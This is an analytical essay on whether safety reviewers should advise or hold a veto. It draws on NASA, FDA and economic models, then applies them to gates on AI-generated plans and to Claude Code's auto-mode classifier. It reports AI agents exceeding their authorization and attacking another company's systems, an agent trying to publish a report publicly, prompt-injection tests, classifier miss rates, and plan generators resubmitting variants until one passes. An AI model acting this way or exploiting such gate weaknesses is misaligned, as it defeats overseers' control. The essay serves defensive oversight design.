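| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Energy Secretary, in public, within 45 to 90 days | None; too few recommendations | Nothing |
| FDA drug committees | FDA must give the affected parties a decision or explain the delay | 88 percent for 2010–2021; 57 percent in 2025 | Votes that matched the FDA's action |
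| GAO | Agency head, to Congress, within 180 days | 77 percent; 72 percent at NASA | Recommendations made five years earlier |

These figures don't support a ranking of the four reviewers, because each figure measures something different. The figures also share two faults that make advice look more influential than it is.

Reviewers can raise their acceptance rate by choosing what to recommend. Suppose a reviewer knows of 60 cheap improvements and 40 expensive ones, and the agency will accept 90 percent of the cheap ones and 20 percent of the expensive ones. If the reviewer recommends them all, the agency accepts 62 out of 100. If the reviewer tires of refusals and drops 30 of the expensive ones, the agency accepts 56 out of 70. The acceptance rate rises from 62 to 80 percent, but the public loses six expensive improvements. A reviewer whose budget depends on looking effective has a reason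 to make that trade. Vague wording has a similar effect, as when NASA concurred with nearly everything the panel wrote about the shuttle.

The second fault is that some changes would have happened anyway. The FDA data allow a rough check. Of the 207 new drugs in the main comparison, the agency eventually approved 162, so a committee that voted "yes" every time would have matched the FDA 78 percent of the time. The real committees matched it 88 percent of the time. They could clearly tell good applications from bad ones, because the FDA approved nearly all the drugs they supported and only a third of those they opposed. But the FDA's own reviewers had studied the same trials and might have reached the same decisions even if the committees had never met.

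Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate of agreement. The advisers may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was already going to do, or the FDA may set up the committee to favor the decision it wants. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, suggests that the agency uses committees to give its decisions public legitimacy. Each explanation could be true for some drugs, and we can't tell from the percentages which one applies.

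Acceptance rates can also miss reviewers' influence. A company may drop a weak application to avoid public criticism from experts, and the rates don't count applications that never reach a vote. The decades of argument over train control would have counted as failure in almost every year before 2008. Still, selective requests and changes that were already under way affect routine recommendations every year, so the published rates probably overstate reviewers' influence on balance.

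Better evidence comes from cases in which an agency had publicly committed to one course and changed it after a reviewer objected, but such cases are rare. Most of the NTSB's 197 open disagreements are with agencies that have heard the advice and not changed course.

### AI developers

Companies that develop advanced AI also have reviewers, mostly their own employees. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model is dangerous and whether the safeguards are adequate. It advises the company's leadership, which decides. The board of directors can reverse that decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. These roles may change, since *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI intended to revise its rules after its AI agents attacked another company's systems.

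Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and informed the board. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A company can weaken such a rule without outside approval, but Congress made that much harder for NASA by writing the panel into law.

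Outside reviewers may soon see more of AI companies' work. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026). Embedded evaluators could examine work before a company has settled on a plan, when advice is easiest to follow. But they could stop a release or publish an objection only if their agreements with the companies gave them those powers. The experience at the nuclear weapons sites suggests that evaluators should also ask what happens if somebody stops inviting them to meetings.

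On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor can report that a company has broken its own rules, but the company decides what to do next.

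The day before, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) described a company that did stop a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorized to do. This is good evidence that test results can lead a company to halt a valuable product without an outside veto. It is weaker evidence that advisers have influence, since OpenAI's leaders could read the results themselves. They also had unusually strong reasons for caution after a summer of public incidents involving the company's agents.

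The European Commission, by contrast, has what amounts to a veto over general-purpose AI models in the European market. Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, it can request that a company restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the Commission in court but cannot overrule it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. The company could still sell the same model outside the EU.

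## When does a power to stop add anything to advice?

A power to stop a plan improves on advice when the person in charge would ignore a warning worth heeding. If that person would have listened, the power changes nothing, and if the warnings are usually wrong, it can do harm. Since the 1980s, economists have studied such situations with simple mathematical models of people who have different information and different goals. Their results support a veto less often than one might expect, though several rest on assumptions that fit a safety panel badly.

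### Why advice loses detail

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who knows one number that a decision-maker does not, such as how dangerous a plan is. The expert sends a message that the decision-maker cannot check, and the decision-maker then acts. The outcome matters to both of them, and the message affects them only through that action. Both know how their interests differ.

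Suppose the danger is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a manager wants precautions that match it exactly. The reviewer always wants 0.1 more than that. If the manager believed every number the reviewer reported, a reviewer who found a danger of 0.3 would report 0.4. The manager would learn to subtract 0.1, the reviewer would add more, and soon the manager could learn nothing from an exact number.

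The manager can still believe a cruder message. Suppose "low" means a danger below 0.3 and "high" means a danger above it. The manager sets precautions at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A reviewer who finds a danger of exactly 0.3 wants precautions of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses. Below 0.3 the reviewer prefers the response to "low", and above it the response to "high". The reviewer therefore gains nothing by misreporting, and the manager can believe both words. Three messages would be credible if the reviewer wanted only 0.05 more than the manager, but none would be if the reviewer wanted 0.25 more.

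Crawford and Sobel showed that the expert always communicates this way, in effect reporting only the range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, advice becomes more informative as the two sides' interests grow closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected mistakes in the proof of the central theorem, which still holds.

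A safety panel differs from this expert because others can check some of what it reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates models like Crawford and Sobel's from models of "verifiable disclosure", in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. The NASA panel's count of the shuttle's outdated drawings was closer to verifiable disclosure, since NASA could count them too. But when the panel wrote that its concerns had never been greater, officials who thought it always worried too much could discount the statement. The panel also publishes every year, so if an exaggeration came to light, its next report would be less convincing.

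### Formal and real authority

A reviewer with a veto may still have little control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate with partly shared interests face several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. Either can try to learn which is best. A superior who knows the facts chooses the project they prefer, but an uninformed superior approves whatever the subordinate suggests, because a blind choice could be much worse.

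Suppose the superior learns the facts 20 percent of the time and the subordinate 90 percent. The superior's choice prevails in 20 percent of cases and the subordinate's in 72 percent. In the other 8 percent, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The superior could overrule the subordinate every time but usually has no grounds to, and overload and urgent deadlines make such grounds rarer. If NASA's panel had a veto, it would often be in the position of the uninformed superior, because its members are part-time and it has a staff of two.

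Aghion and Tirole mention an exception in a footnote that matters a good deal for safety. If one of the plausible projects would do real damage, an uninformed superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces hard evidence that rules out the damaging project. The superior then has a veto and puts the burden of proof on the proposer, so she needs to be able to check the evidence but not produce it.

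### Consulting, delegating and vetoing

A decision-maker could also hand the decision to the expert. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that this works better than asking for advice unless their conflict of interest is too large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty.

In the precautions example, the manager does better by letting the reviewer decide than by acting on the reviewer's vague advice. The manager's loss is the square of the gap between the precautions the manager wants and those taken. A manager who acts on "low" and "high" loses about 0.031 on average, because the messages are crude. A reviewer in charge would always take 0.1 more precautions than the manager wants, for a loss of only 0.01.

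The model supports giving a safety panel control only on the assumption that the panel knows the danger exactly. At NASA the program usually knows the most, and the panel judges the program's analyses, so the model could just as well support leaving the decision to the program. Dessein also found that a decision-maker who delegates but keeps a veto typically does worse than one who delegates completely, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

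Those results concern decisions of degree, but a launch review has to choose between yes and no. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen modeled that kind of choice in *Accept or Reject?* (2014). In their model, when the decision-maker has no independent information, advice credible enough to follow leads to the same decisions as giving the expert control. If the expert is too biased to believe, taking advice is better than giving up control because the decision-maker can ignore the advice.

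Garfagnini and colleagues also studied a rule requiring both people to consent. Each becomes less cautious, because a "yes" has an effect only if the other person has also seen enough to say "yes". In the simplest version, with even odds, equal stakes and no bias, a person deciding alone approves a project whose evidence scores above 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, but when two people must both approve, each accepts anything above 0.33. If the adviser is biased, the decision-maker does better to take advice and then decide alone.

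The adviser in that model leans toward approval, like a program manager, so the ranking may not hold for a safety panel that leans against approval. But anyone who signs a launch certificate can be tempted to rely on the other signers.

In models of a veto, the proposer has the better information, and the reviewer can only approve or refuse. Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, showed that much then depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose a mission's ambition is again measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The program knows what level the conditions justify but always wants 0.1 more, while the reviewer wants exactly the justified level.

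If a refusal leads to a mission of 0.9, the veto caps missions at 0.9, but the program still gets its extra 0.1 on most of them. The reviewer's average loss falls slightly, from 0.0100 with no veto to about 0.0087. If a refusal leads to a mission of 0.7 or less, Dessein's result implies that the reviewer would be better off with no veto, because the reviewer would keep refusing proposals slightly above the fallback, and the program, expecting this, would stop revealing what it knew.

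Mylovanov proved that a reviewer who can choose the fallback, meaning what happens after a veto, can use a veto to achieve anything that other fixed rules could, as long as the proposer's bias is always in the same direction. Even with a veto, NASA's panel could not have chosen its fallback. Refusing a crewed return in Starliner meant using a Dragon, but refusing to fly the shuttle meant grounding the fleet.

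The British Parliament reviews certain government rules under two procedures. Under one, a rule takes effect only if Parliament approves it. Under the other, a rule takes effect unless Parliament rejects it within 40 days. If Parliament is too busy to consider a rule, the rule is blocked under the first procedure, just as a rejection would block it, but takes effect under the second.

Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (2007) is more favorable to vetoes. In his model, a veto is better than delegation if it leads the proposer to drop poor projects that would otherwise have gone ahead, and if such projects are common enough. This may be the best argument for a safety veto, but it would be hard to confirm from the record, because a veto that deterred bad plans would rarely be used.

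Hu and Lei found in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* that a veto is part of the best arrangement when the proposer wants the same thing whatever the facts are, and the person with the veto is more averse to the risks of leaving the status quo. That would describe a program determined to fly regardless of its data. Most NASA managers don't fit that description because they fear accidents too.

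### A worked example

In this invented example, a program produces 1,000 plans, of which 50 are harmful. A selective reviewer flags 40 of the harmful plans and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so about 30 percent of flagged plans are harmful. Stopping any plan causes a loss of 1, and an accident causes a loss of 100.

A manager might feel the full loss from a stop but only 2 of the 100 from an accident, perhaps because most of the damage would fall on the crew or on a later manager. For a flagged plan, this manager compares a certain loss of 1 from stopping with a 30 percent chance of losing 2 from going ahead, an expected loss of about 0.6. The manager therefore overrides every flag, all 50 harmful plans go ahead, and the average loss is 5 per plan. If the flags were binding, the 135 stops would add up to a loss of 135, and the 10 harmful plans the reviewer missed would add 1,000. The average loss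 would then be 1.135 per plan, so the veto removes more than three-quarters of the loss.

A manager who feels the full damage of 100 stops every flagged plan anyway, so the veto adds nothing. This manager would also stop the unflagged plans, because about 1.16 percent of them are harmful and going ahead with one causes an average loss of 1.16, slightly more than the loss from stopping it. Managers who feel between about 3.4 and 86.5 of the damage follow the advice exactly. The veto therefore helps only with a manager who feels less than about 3.4 percent of the damage.

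Now suppose a nervous reviewer flags 95 percent of harmful plans and 60 percent of sound ones, and an accident causes a loss of only 10. Less than 8 percent of the flagged plans are harmful, so going ahead with one causes an average loss of 0.77, which is less than the loss from stopping it. A manager who takes the full 10 into account overrides every flag and is right to do so. The average loss is then 0.50 per plan, the same as with no review, while binding flags would raise it to 0.64.

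| Reviewer | Cost of an accident | What the manager feels | Loss per plan with advice | Loss per plan with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 100 | 2 | 5.00 | 1.135 |
| Selective | 100 | 50 | 1.135 | 1.135 |
| Selective | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nervous | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Nervous | 100 | 2 | 5.00 | 0.87 |

The break-even point is the loss from a stop divided by the chance that a flagged plan is harmful. It is about 3.4 for the selective reviewer and 13 for the nervous one. A veto helps only if the actual loss from an accident is above the break-even point and the loss the manager feels is below it.

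Nobody can calculate these rates for NASA's panel because it does not pass or flag individual launches. But the break-even point can be high even in spaceflight. If a flagged launch has a 1 percent chance of disaster, the disaster has to be more than 100 times as bad as the delay for stopping the launch to make sense.

Managers may also override a warning because they don't believe it, as Michael Griffin did with the foam rating before Discovery's 2006 flight. A manager who feels the full harm of 100 but puts its chance at 0.5 percent will go ahead, just like one who feels only 2. In that case, a veto helps only if the reviewer's estimate is more accurate than the manager's.

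### How people respond to a veto

The example treats everyone's behavior as fixed, but publicity alone could change what a manager does. The manager who feels 2 would heed the selective reviewer after feeling only about 1.4 more. If a published warning made an accident that much worse for whoever had ignored it, the loss would fall from 5 to 1.135 without any veto. The panel's threat to report NASA's secrecy about commercial crew worked roughly this way. Publicity has less effect when managers expect to have left the job before anything goes wrong, or when a warning is too general for anyone to say who ignored it.

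A veto could also change the quality of the plans people propose. If it deterred people from proposing bad plans, as in Marino's model, and the share of harmful plans fell from 5 to 2.5 percent, the loss under the selective reviewer's veto would be about 0.62. If people grew careless because they expected the reviewer to catch their mistakes, and the share rose to 10 percent, the loss would be 2.17. That is far less than the loss under a manager who ignores all advice, but nearly twice the loss under one who follows it.

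A loss of candor could do more damage. If staff hid enough for the selective reviewer to catch only 40 percent of harmful plans, the loss with a veto would be about 3.1. Aghion and Tirole worked out when a subordinate would hide information. A better-informed superior is more likely to impose a different project, so the subordinate weighs the benefit of that project against the chance of getting their own way. Suppose the superior's favorite project would give the subordinate 60 percent of the benefit that the subordinate's own favorite would. The subordinate would keep quiet if they had a 90 percent chance of identifying their own favorite, but would share what they know if the chance were 40 percent. Subordinates whom nobody can overrule don't have this reason to keep quiet.

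By this reasoning, people should be more frank with an advisory panel than with one that can block them. NASA's commercial crew program was not frank with the panel, even though the panel could not block it. Fear of an embarrassing report may also make people less frank.

Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, are less worried about concealment. In their model, an overseer such as a court can only accept or reject a new regulation, and sees only part of the agency's work on it. The agency has no reason to hide that work, because evidence of effort makes approval more likely. But both sides in the model want a better regulation, and the hidden information is about effort rather than bad news. An engineer who has found a cracked valve is more like Aghion and Tirole's subordinate.

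Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson did find another distortion. The threat of rejection can raise the quality of regulation, but it also leads the agency to do too much of the work the overseer can see and too little of the rest. A court can easily check whether an agency answered every objection, but it may struggle to judge the science. A launch review with a veto might likewise lead engineers to prepare more complete paperwork but spend less time on the informal discussions in which they work out what is wrong.

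They also distinguish an agency that works too little from one that pursues the wrong goals. A strict overseer can improve the work of a lazy agency, as long as the agency doesn't give up altogether. When the goals are wrong, the overseer helps only by deterring action, and a ban would do at least as well. Similarly, in the example with the manager who feels only 2, banning every plan would mean a loss of 1.00 per plan, compared with 1.135 under the selective reviewer's veto. Letting such a manager propose plans is worthwhile only if the reviewer is quite accurate.

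A veto would also shift some of the blame for accidents from managers to reviewers. A manager could point out that the reviewer had approved the plan, and a manager who expects to have that excuse may check plans less carefully when the reviewer hasn't objected. Reviewers would be blamed for approving plans that ended in disaster but rarely for needless delays, since nobody can prove that a canceled mission would have been safe. That could make a selective reviewer too cautious. There would also be some pressure to approve, because a reviewer who refuses a widely respected manager's plan risks looking like the one who made the mistake.

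Reviewers can have other motives too. Mylovanov recounts how a member of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote an unofficial opinion that a product made by Hydrolevel was unsafe. The member had no power to stop anyone from selling or buying the product, but a competitor used the opinion to discourage sales, and Hydrolevel eventually went out of business. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable. The society then required someone who had not worked on an opinion to review and approve it.

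## What authority would a gate on AI-generated plans need?

A plan generator is an AI system that proposes a course of action for others to approve or carry out. A gate on its plans needs the power to prevent any action until the gate approves, which NASA's panel has never had. It also needs evidence not selected by the plan generator, and limits on how easily people can overrule it. An absolute veto makes sense for only a few kinds of plan, because most of the plans stopped by even a fairly accurate gate would be sound.

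### Three proposals

Eric Drexler of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford argues in his 2023 open agency model against relying on a single AI agent to both make a plan and act on it. Instead, people would give a goal to generative models, such as large language models, which would propose many different plans. Other models would independently criticize and compare the plans and help select one. Separate agents would then carry it out in small steps, within a schedule and a budget, while further systems monitored the results.

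Rejecting a plan is routine in this arrangement. Plans take little effort to produce and most go unused, so another can easily replace a rejected one. NASA seldom has such a ready replacement. When it decided not to bring the Starliner crew home in their own capsule, it had only one other American vehicle to send.

Drexler assigns roles but says little about authority. His critics "help select" a plan, and he doesn't say whether a manager could go ahead with one that all of them rejected. He also allows one capable model to fill every role, in which case the critics might share the planner's mistakes.

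*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the approver more authority. Any AI system may generate the plan, but a separate verifier must approve it before it can affect the world. The verifier uses a world model, which predicts what the plan would do, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. It must prove that the plan meets the specification, or at least put an upper limit on the chance that it does not. Above some level of risk, the developer has the burden of showing that the system is safe.

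For example, an AI system might design DNA sequences for a laboratory to make. The laboratory would make a sequence only if the verifier showed that the risk of someone using it to cause harm was below a set limit.

Refusal can be more complicated when a system is already running. Switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup that can bring such a system to a safe state. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it stops or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

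Time limits help because errors in the world model accumulate. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 1,000, that minimum is about 90 percent for 100 steps but 37 percent for 1,000.

A program of a few hundred lines can check a proof, even if finding the proof was extremely hard. This is close to the exception in Aghion and Tirole's footnote, in which a superior must be able to check the evidence but doesn't have to be able to produce it. But a proof establishes only that a plan meets its specification, and nobody has a formal definition of "harm" that covers everything an AI system might do. Developers can substitute something easier to measure, but a system that searches hard for plans that satisfy the substitute may find harmful ones.

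Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a program based on these ideas with £59 million, and Dalrymple was the program's first director. In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) described the approver as a "gatekeeper" AI that would identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents. But late that year the agency dropped its plan to pay a team to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to come from the leading AI companies.

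His successor as director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international consensus on using gatekeepers had become "less likely". The program moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical verification, which it is applying to cybersecurity first. The program's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This is a serious problem for any gatekeeper, because someone who can download a dangerous model can run it without one.

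Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a guardrail that uses probabilities instead of proofs. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. When another AI system proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would violate at least one plausible reading of a safety rule. If the chance was above a threshold, the guardrail would block the action, and it could also substitute a safer one or refer the case to people.

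Suppose an AI system that manages a hospital's computers proposes to move the patient records to a new database and delete the old copy. The rule is "do not harm the records", which could mean not losing them, not making them unavailable or not exposing them to outsiders. The chances that the plan violates these readings are 0.1, 0.1 and 5 percent. A guardrail that blocks plans above a 2 percent threshold would pass this one if it used the average, which is about 1.7 percent. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe would block it, because it uses the chance of violating at least one reading, which is 5 percent or more.

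A risk limit that sounds strict for a single action can be too loose when it applies to thousands. NASA's limit for the risk of losing a commercial crew is 1 in 270. If 10,000 plans a day each had that chance of causing serious harm, about 37 of them would cause it every day.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guardrail might not guarantee safety, especially if the other system hides its goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for the Scientist AI by a team Bengio led. According to the introduction to Rob Wiblin's April 2026 interview with Bengio, critics doubt that the approach would be so sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. For the short term, Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting existing language models as guardrails, and some software companies already do something similar.

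### Approval in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally required the user by default to approve every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In March 2026, the company introduced "auto mode", in which a classifier checks the agent's actions instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment.

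Anthropic turned auto mode on by default for most individual and team subscribers in August. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users had approved 97 percent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that they were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

The company also had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

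Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result. The testers were also not protecting their own files, and people with more to lose might do better. But the decline over a session is hard to dismiss, because the early and late prompts came from the same kind of tester in the same artificial setting.

People do push back on bigger questions, rejecting 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Many may just prefer a different design, so this is weak evidence that they notice danger, but they do seem to read the plans. A gate that relies on careful human judgment should probably require it rarely, and for whole plans.

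Estimates of the classifier's accuracy vary widely. The blog gu-log (2026) reported figures Anthropic published in March, which showed that the full system missed 17 percent of the actions in which an agent had gone too far. The sample had only 52 such actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 30 percent. The first stage alone missed 6.6 percent but stopped 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. The second stage cut those wrong stops to 0.4 percent but let more of the bad actions through.

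An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate on tasks where it was unclear how much the user had authorized, partly because the classifier did not check some file changes. The study's figures in the table come from *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary by BestHub.

| Test of the classifier | Acceptable actions stopped | Harmful or unauthorized actions missed |
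|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's figures from March 2026 | 0.4% | 17% |
| Commands from the study with paid testers | Not reported | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the classifier | Not reported | 7% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 19.8% | 81% |

The researchers chose hard cases, so the last row is weak evidence about ordinary use. But a gate is most useful in hard cases. A company could report a low miss rate for years if most of the harmful plans in its tests were obvious.

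A gate can also easily get credit that belongs to the plan generator. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with no permission checks, only 0.09 percent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without the gate.

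Users can still avoid the gate. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, but according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a rule that denies an action applies even in that mode. In auto mode, the classifier should never approve sending a user's secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, so the rule gives the classifier a veto over the agent but not over the user.

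### What the gate must be able to do

The hospital's plan to move its records is a useful test of the powers a gate would need. The gate would rule on what a model proposes to do after its release, whereas review bodies at AI companies mostly decide whether to release the model.

**Control over execution.** The plan generator should not hold the password for deleting records. A simple program should release it only for a plan the gate has approved. NASA launched Discovery in 2006 although its chief engineer and safety chief had declined to concur, but it did so openly. Launching a shuttle requires hundreds of people to cooperate, while software can delete a database before anyone notices. In 2026 several AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorized, so instructing an agent to wait for approval would be a weak safeguard on its own.

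If the gate doesn't answer, the plan should wait. At NASA a program can keep working during an appeal, so a slow answer favors the program. The effect would be much worse with a fast plan generator, because it could submit more plans than the gate can review, and every unreviewed plan would go ahead. Waiting can also be dangerous, for instance if the old database is failing, so the hospital should approve a fallback in advance, such as switching doctors to a read-only copy of the records.

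The burden of proof should be on whoever wants to delete the old records to show that the new ones are complete. NASA seems to have insisted on proof of Starliner's safety only after thrusters had failed with a crew aboard. A gate should require proof from the start. NASA can spend months on the evidence for one flight, but nobody could do that for thousands of plans a day. A routine test might be enough to justify copying the records, while deleting the originals should require a successful trial of restoring them from a backup.

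The gate needs access to evidence, so it should be able to read the system's logs, count the records in both databases and run the trial itself. A gate that sees only the plan generator's summary is in much the same position as NASA's panel when the commercial crew program withheld information from it. Human managers can present data optimistically, but an AI, unlike them, could write a thousand versions of a proposal overnight and submit whichever one passes. The gate may therefore face plans that have in effect been selected for looking safe.

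Suppose a gate catches 90 percent of harmful plans, and a plan generator submits ten harmful versions of the same plan. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, and the same rule here would limit the chance to about 27 percent. Similar versions would often fail for the same reason, which lowers these figures, but a system that learned from each refusal could raise them. The gate should therefore count the refused versions and show them to whoever reviews the next one. Detailed reasons for a refusal help correct an honest mistake, but they also help a plan generator produce a plan that only looks better.

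**Overrides.** Someone at the hospital should be able to override the gate when it is wrong, but not the manager whose deadline depends on the move. Whoever overrides it should record the reasons in writing before the plan runs, which NASA's handbook does not require of a manager who rejects a dissent. Before an irreversible step, the hospital could also wait a day so that a second person can read the reasons and object. Delaying every small action by a day would make an AI agent nearly useless, so most overrides should take effect at once.

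**Independence.** The department that wants the new database should not pay for the gate or decide how strict it is. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's programs funded the safety staff who checked them. A separate budget would not be enough for an AI gate, because two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Two checks that each miss 10 percent of harmful plans will together miss 1 percent if their errors are independent, but still 10 percent if their errors are identical. A model from another developer might help. So might a short program that only counts records, because it would fail differently from a language model. The hospital could also submit plans it knows to be harmful and see how many the gate catches, much as Anthropic's study did with its testers.

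**Renewed approval.** The gate should approve a particular version of a plan for a limited time. Otherwise an approval can go unexamined for years, as many of the shuttle's waivers did. AI-generated plans can also change in seconds. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead, but auto mode stopped it. Each approval could specify which records the system may move, where and by when, so that only a change outside those limits needs a new decision. Sending every small change back to the gate would multiply its work.

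The hospital should decide in advance who has the authority to halt the move, to avoid confusion like the panel saw while Starliner was docked. Halting should cut off the agent's access instead of relying on the agent to obey. A person may be too slow, so a simple automatic check should also stop the work if the record counts no longer match. Half-moved records could be more dangerous than either database alone, so the plan should include safe stopping points, and the gate should examine them before approving anything.

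### The workload

These powers are of little use if nobody has time to exercise them. Suppose a plan generator produces 10,000 plans a day, of which 0.1 percent are harmful, and the gate catches 90 percent of the harmful plans but wrongly stops 2 percent of the sound ones. It stops 9 of the 10 harmful plans and about 200 of the 9,990 sound ones, so only about 4 percent of the 209 stopped plans are harmful. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes about 52 hours, a full day's work for six or seven people.

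| Change from the basic example | Plans stopped a day | Share that are harmful | Hours of review | Harmful plans the gate misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 209 | 4% | 52 | 1 |
| Only 0.01% of plans are harmful | 201 | 0.4% | 50 | 0.1 |
| The gate catches 83% of harmful plans and stops 0.4% of sound ones | 48 | 17% | 12 | 1.7 |
| People review every plan, with no automatic gate | 10,000 | 0.1% | 2,500 | Depends on the reviewers |

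A safer plan generator barely reduces the reviewers' work. If only one plan in 10,000 is harmful, people still have to review about 200 flagged plans a day, and they find a harmful one about once in every 223 reviews. After weeks of mostly false alarms, they would naturally assume that the gate was wrong again.

If careless reviewers refused only 13.6 percent of harmful plans, like Anthropic's testers, they would release about eight of the nine that the gate had caught. A reviewer with 15 minutes and the relevant evidence should do much better than a tester clicking through prompts. The hospital would still have to measure its reviewers' accuracy, because easy appeals may make the gate less protective than its own accuracy suggests.

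Reducing wrong stops saves the most time. With the error rates that Anthropic published in March, people would have only 48 plans to review, though the gate would miss more harmful ones. The figure of 48 may be too low, because Anthropic measured single actions. If a plan has 50 actions and the classifier wrongly stops 0.4 percent of them independently, about 18 percent of sound plans would be stopped at least once.

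Many wrong stops would have the same cause, such as a gate that does not recognize one of the hospital's own servers. Anthropic lets organizations give its classifier a list of destinations they trust, so that it stops blocking routine work. Such a list can save hundreds of reviews, but one bad entry could let hundreds of harmful actions through, so changing the list should require at least as much scrutiny as a single plan.

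### Advice, a stop or a veto

The gate needs less authority over some plans than others. The table suggests how its authority could depend on the damage a plan could do and whether anyone could undo it.

| Example | Possible damage | Can anyone undo it? | Suggested authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange a staff web page | Small | Yes | Advice only |
| Delete old draft reports with no backup | Small | No | Stop, with a quick appeal |
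| Switch doctors to the new database while the old one keeps running | Large | Partly; the hospital can switch back, but not undo harm to patients | Stop, with an appeal to someone outside the project |
| Delete the only copy of the patient records | Large | No | Absolute veto |

A gate that only advises avoids most of the workload, and its advice is enough when the person in charge heeds good warnings. But an AI agent may act before anyone reads the warning. Small mistakes can also add up over thousands of plans, so the gate should be able to stop a whole series of plans even if it can only advise on each one.

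A stop that someone can appeal suits most serious plans because it delays them long enough for a person to review them. But reviewers get tired, and managers pressure them. The people who hear appeals would also need enough technical knowledge to challenge both the generated plan and the gate's decision, and few people have it. If the hospital can't find such people, it would be better to run fewer plans than to let somebody approve plans they don't understand.

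An absolute veto protects against tired reviewers and impatient managers, but it leaves nobody to correct a mistake. At the accuracy in the basic example, about 96 percent of the vetoed plans would be sound. The veto should therefore cover only actions that are hardly ever justified, such as deleting records that have no other copy. Even then, an unforeseen exception could arise, such as a court ordering the hospital to delete a patient's file. The hospital could let two senior people change the rule after a delay, but not exempt one plan from it during an argument.

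A veto that blocks too much also encourages people to avoid the gate, as some Claude Code users avoid permission prompts. The veto protects against harmful plans only if someone correctly identifies which plans it covers. If the plan generator could label its own plan "reversible", a mislabeled harmful plan could escape the veto, so the gate should independently check that a second copy of the records exists.
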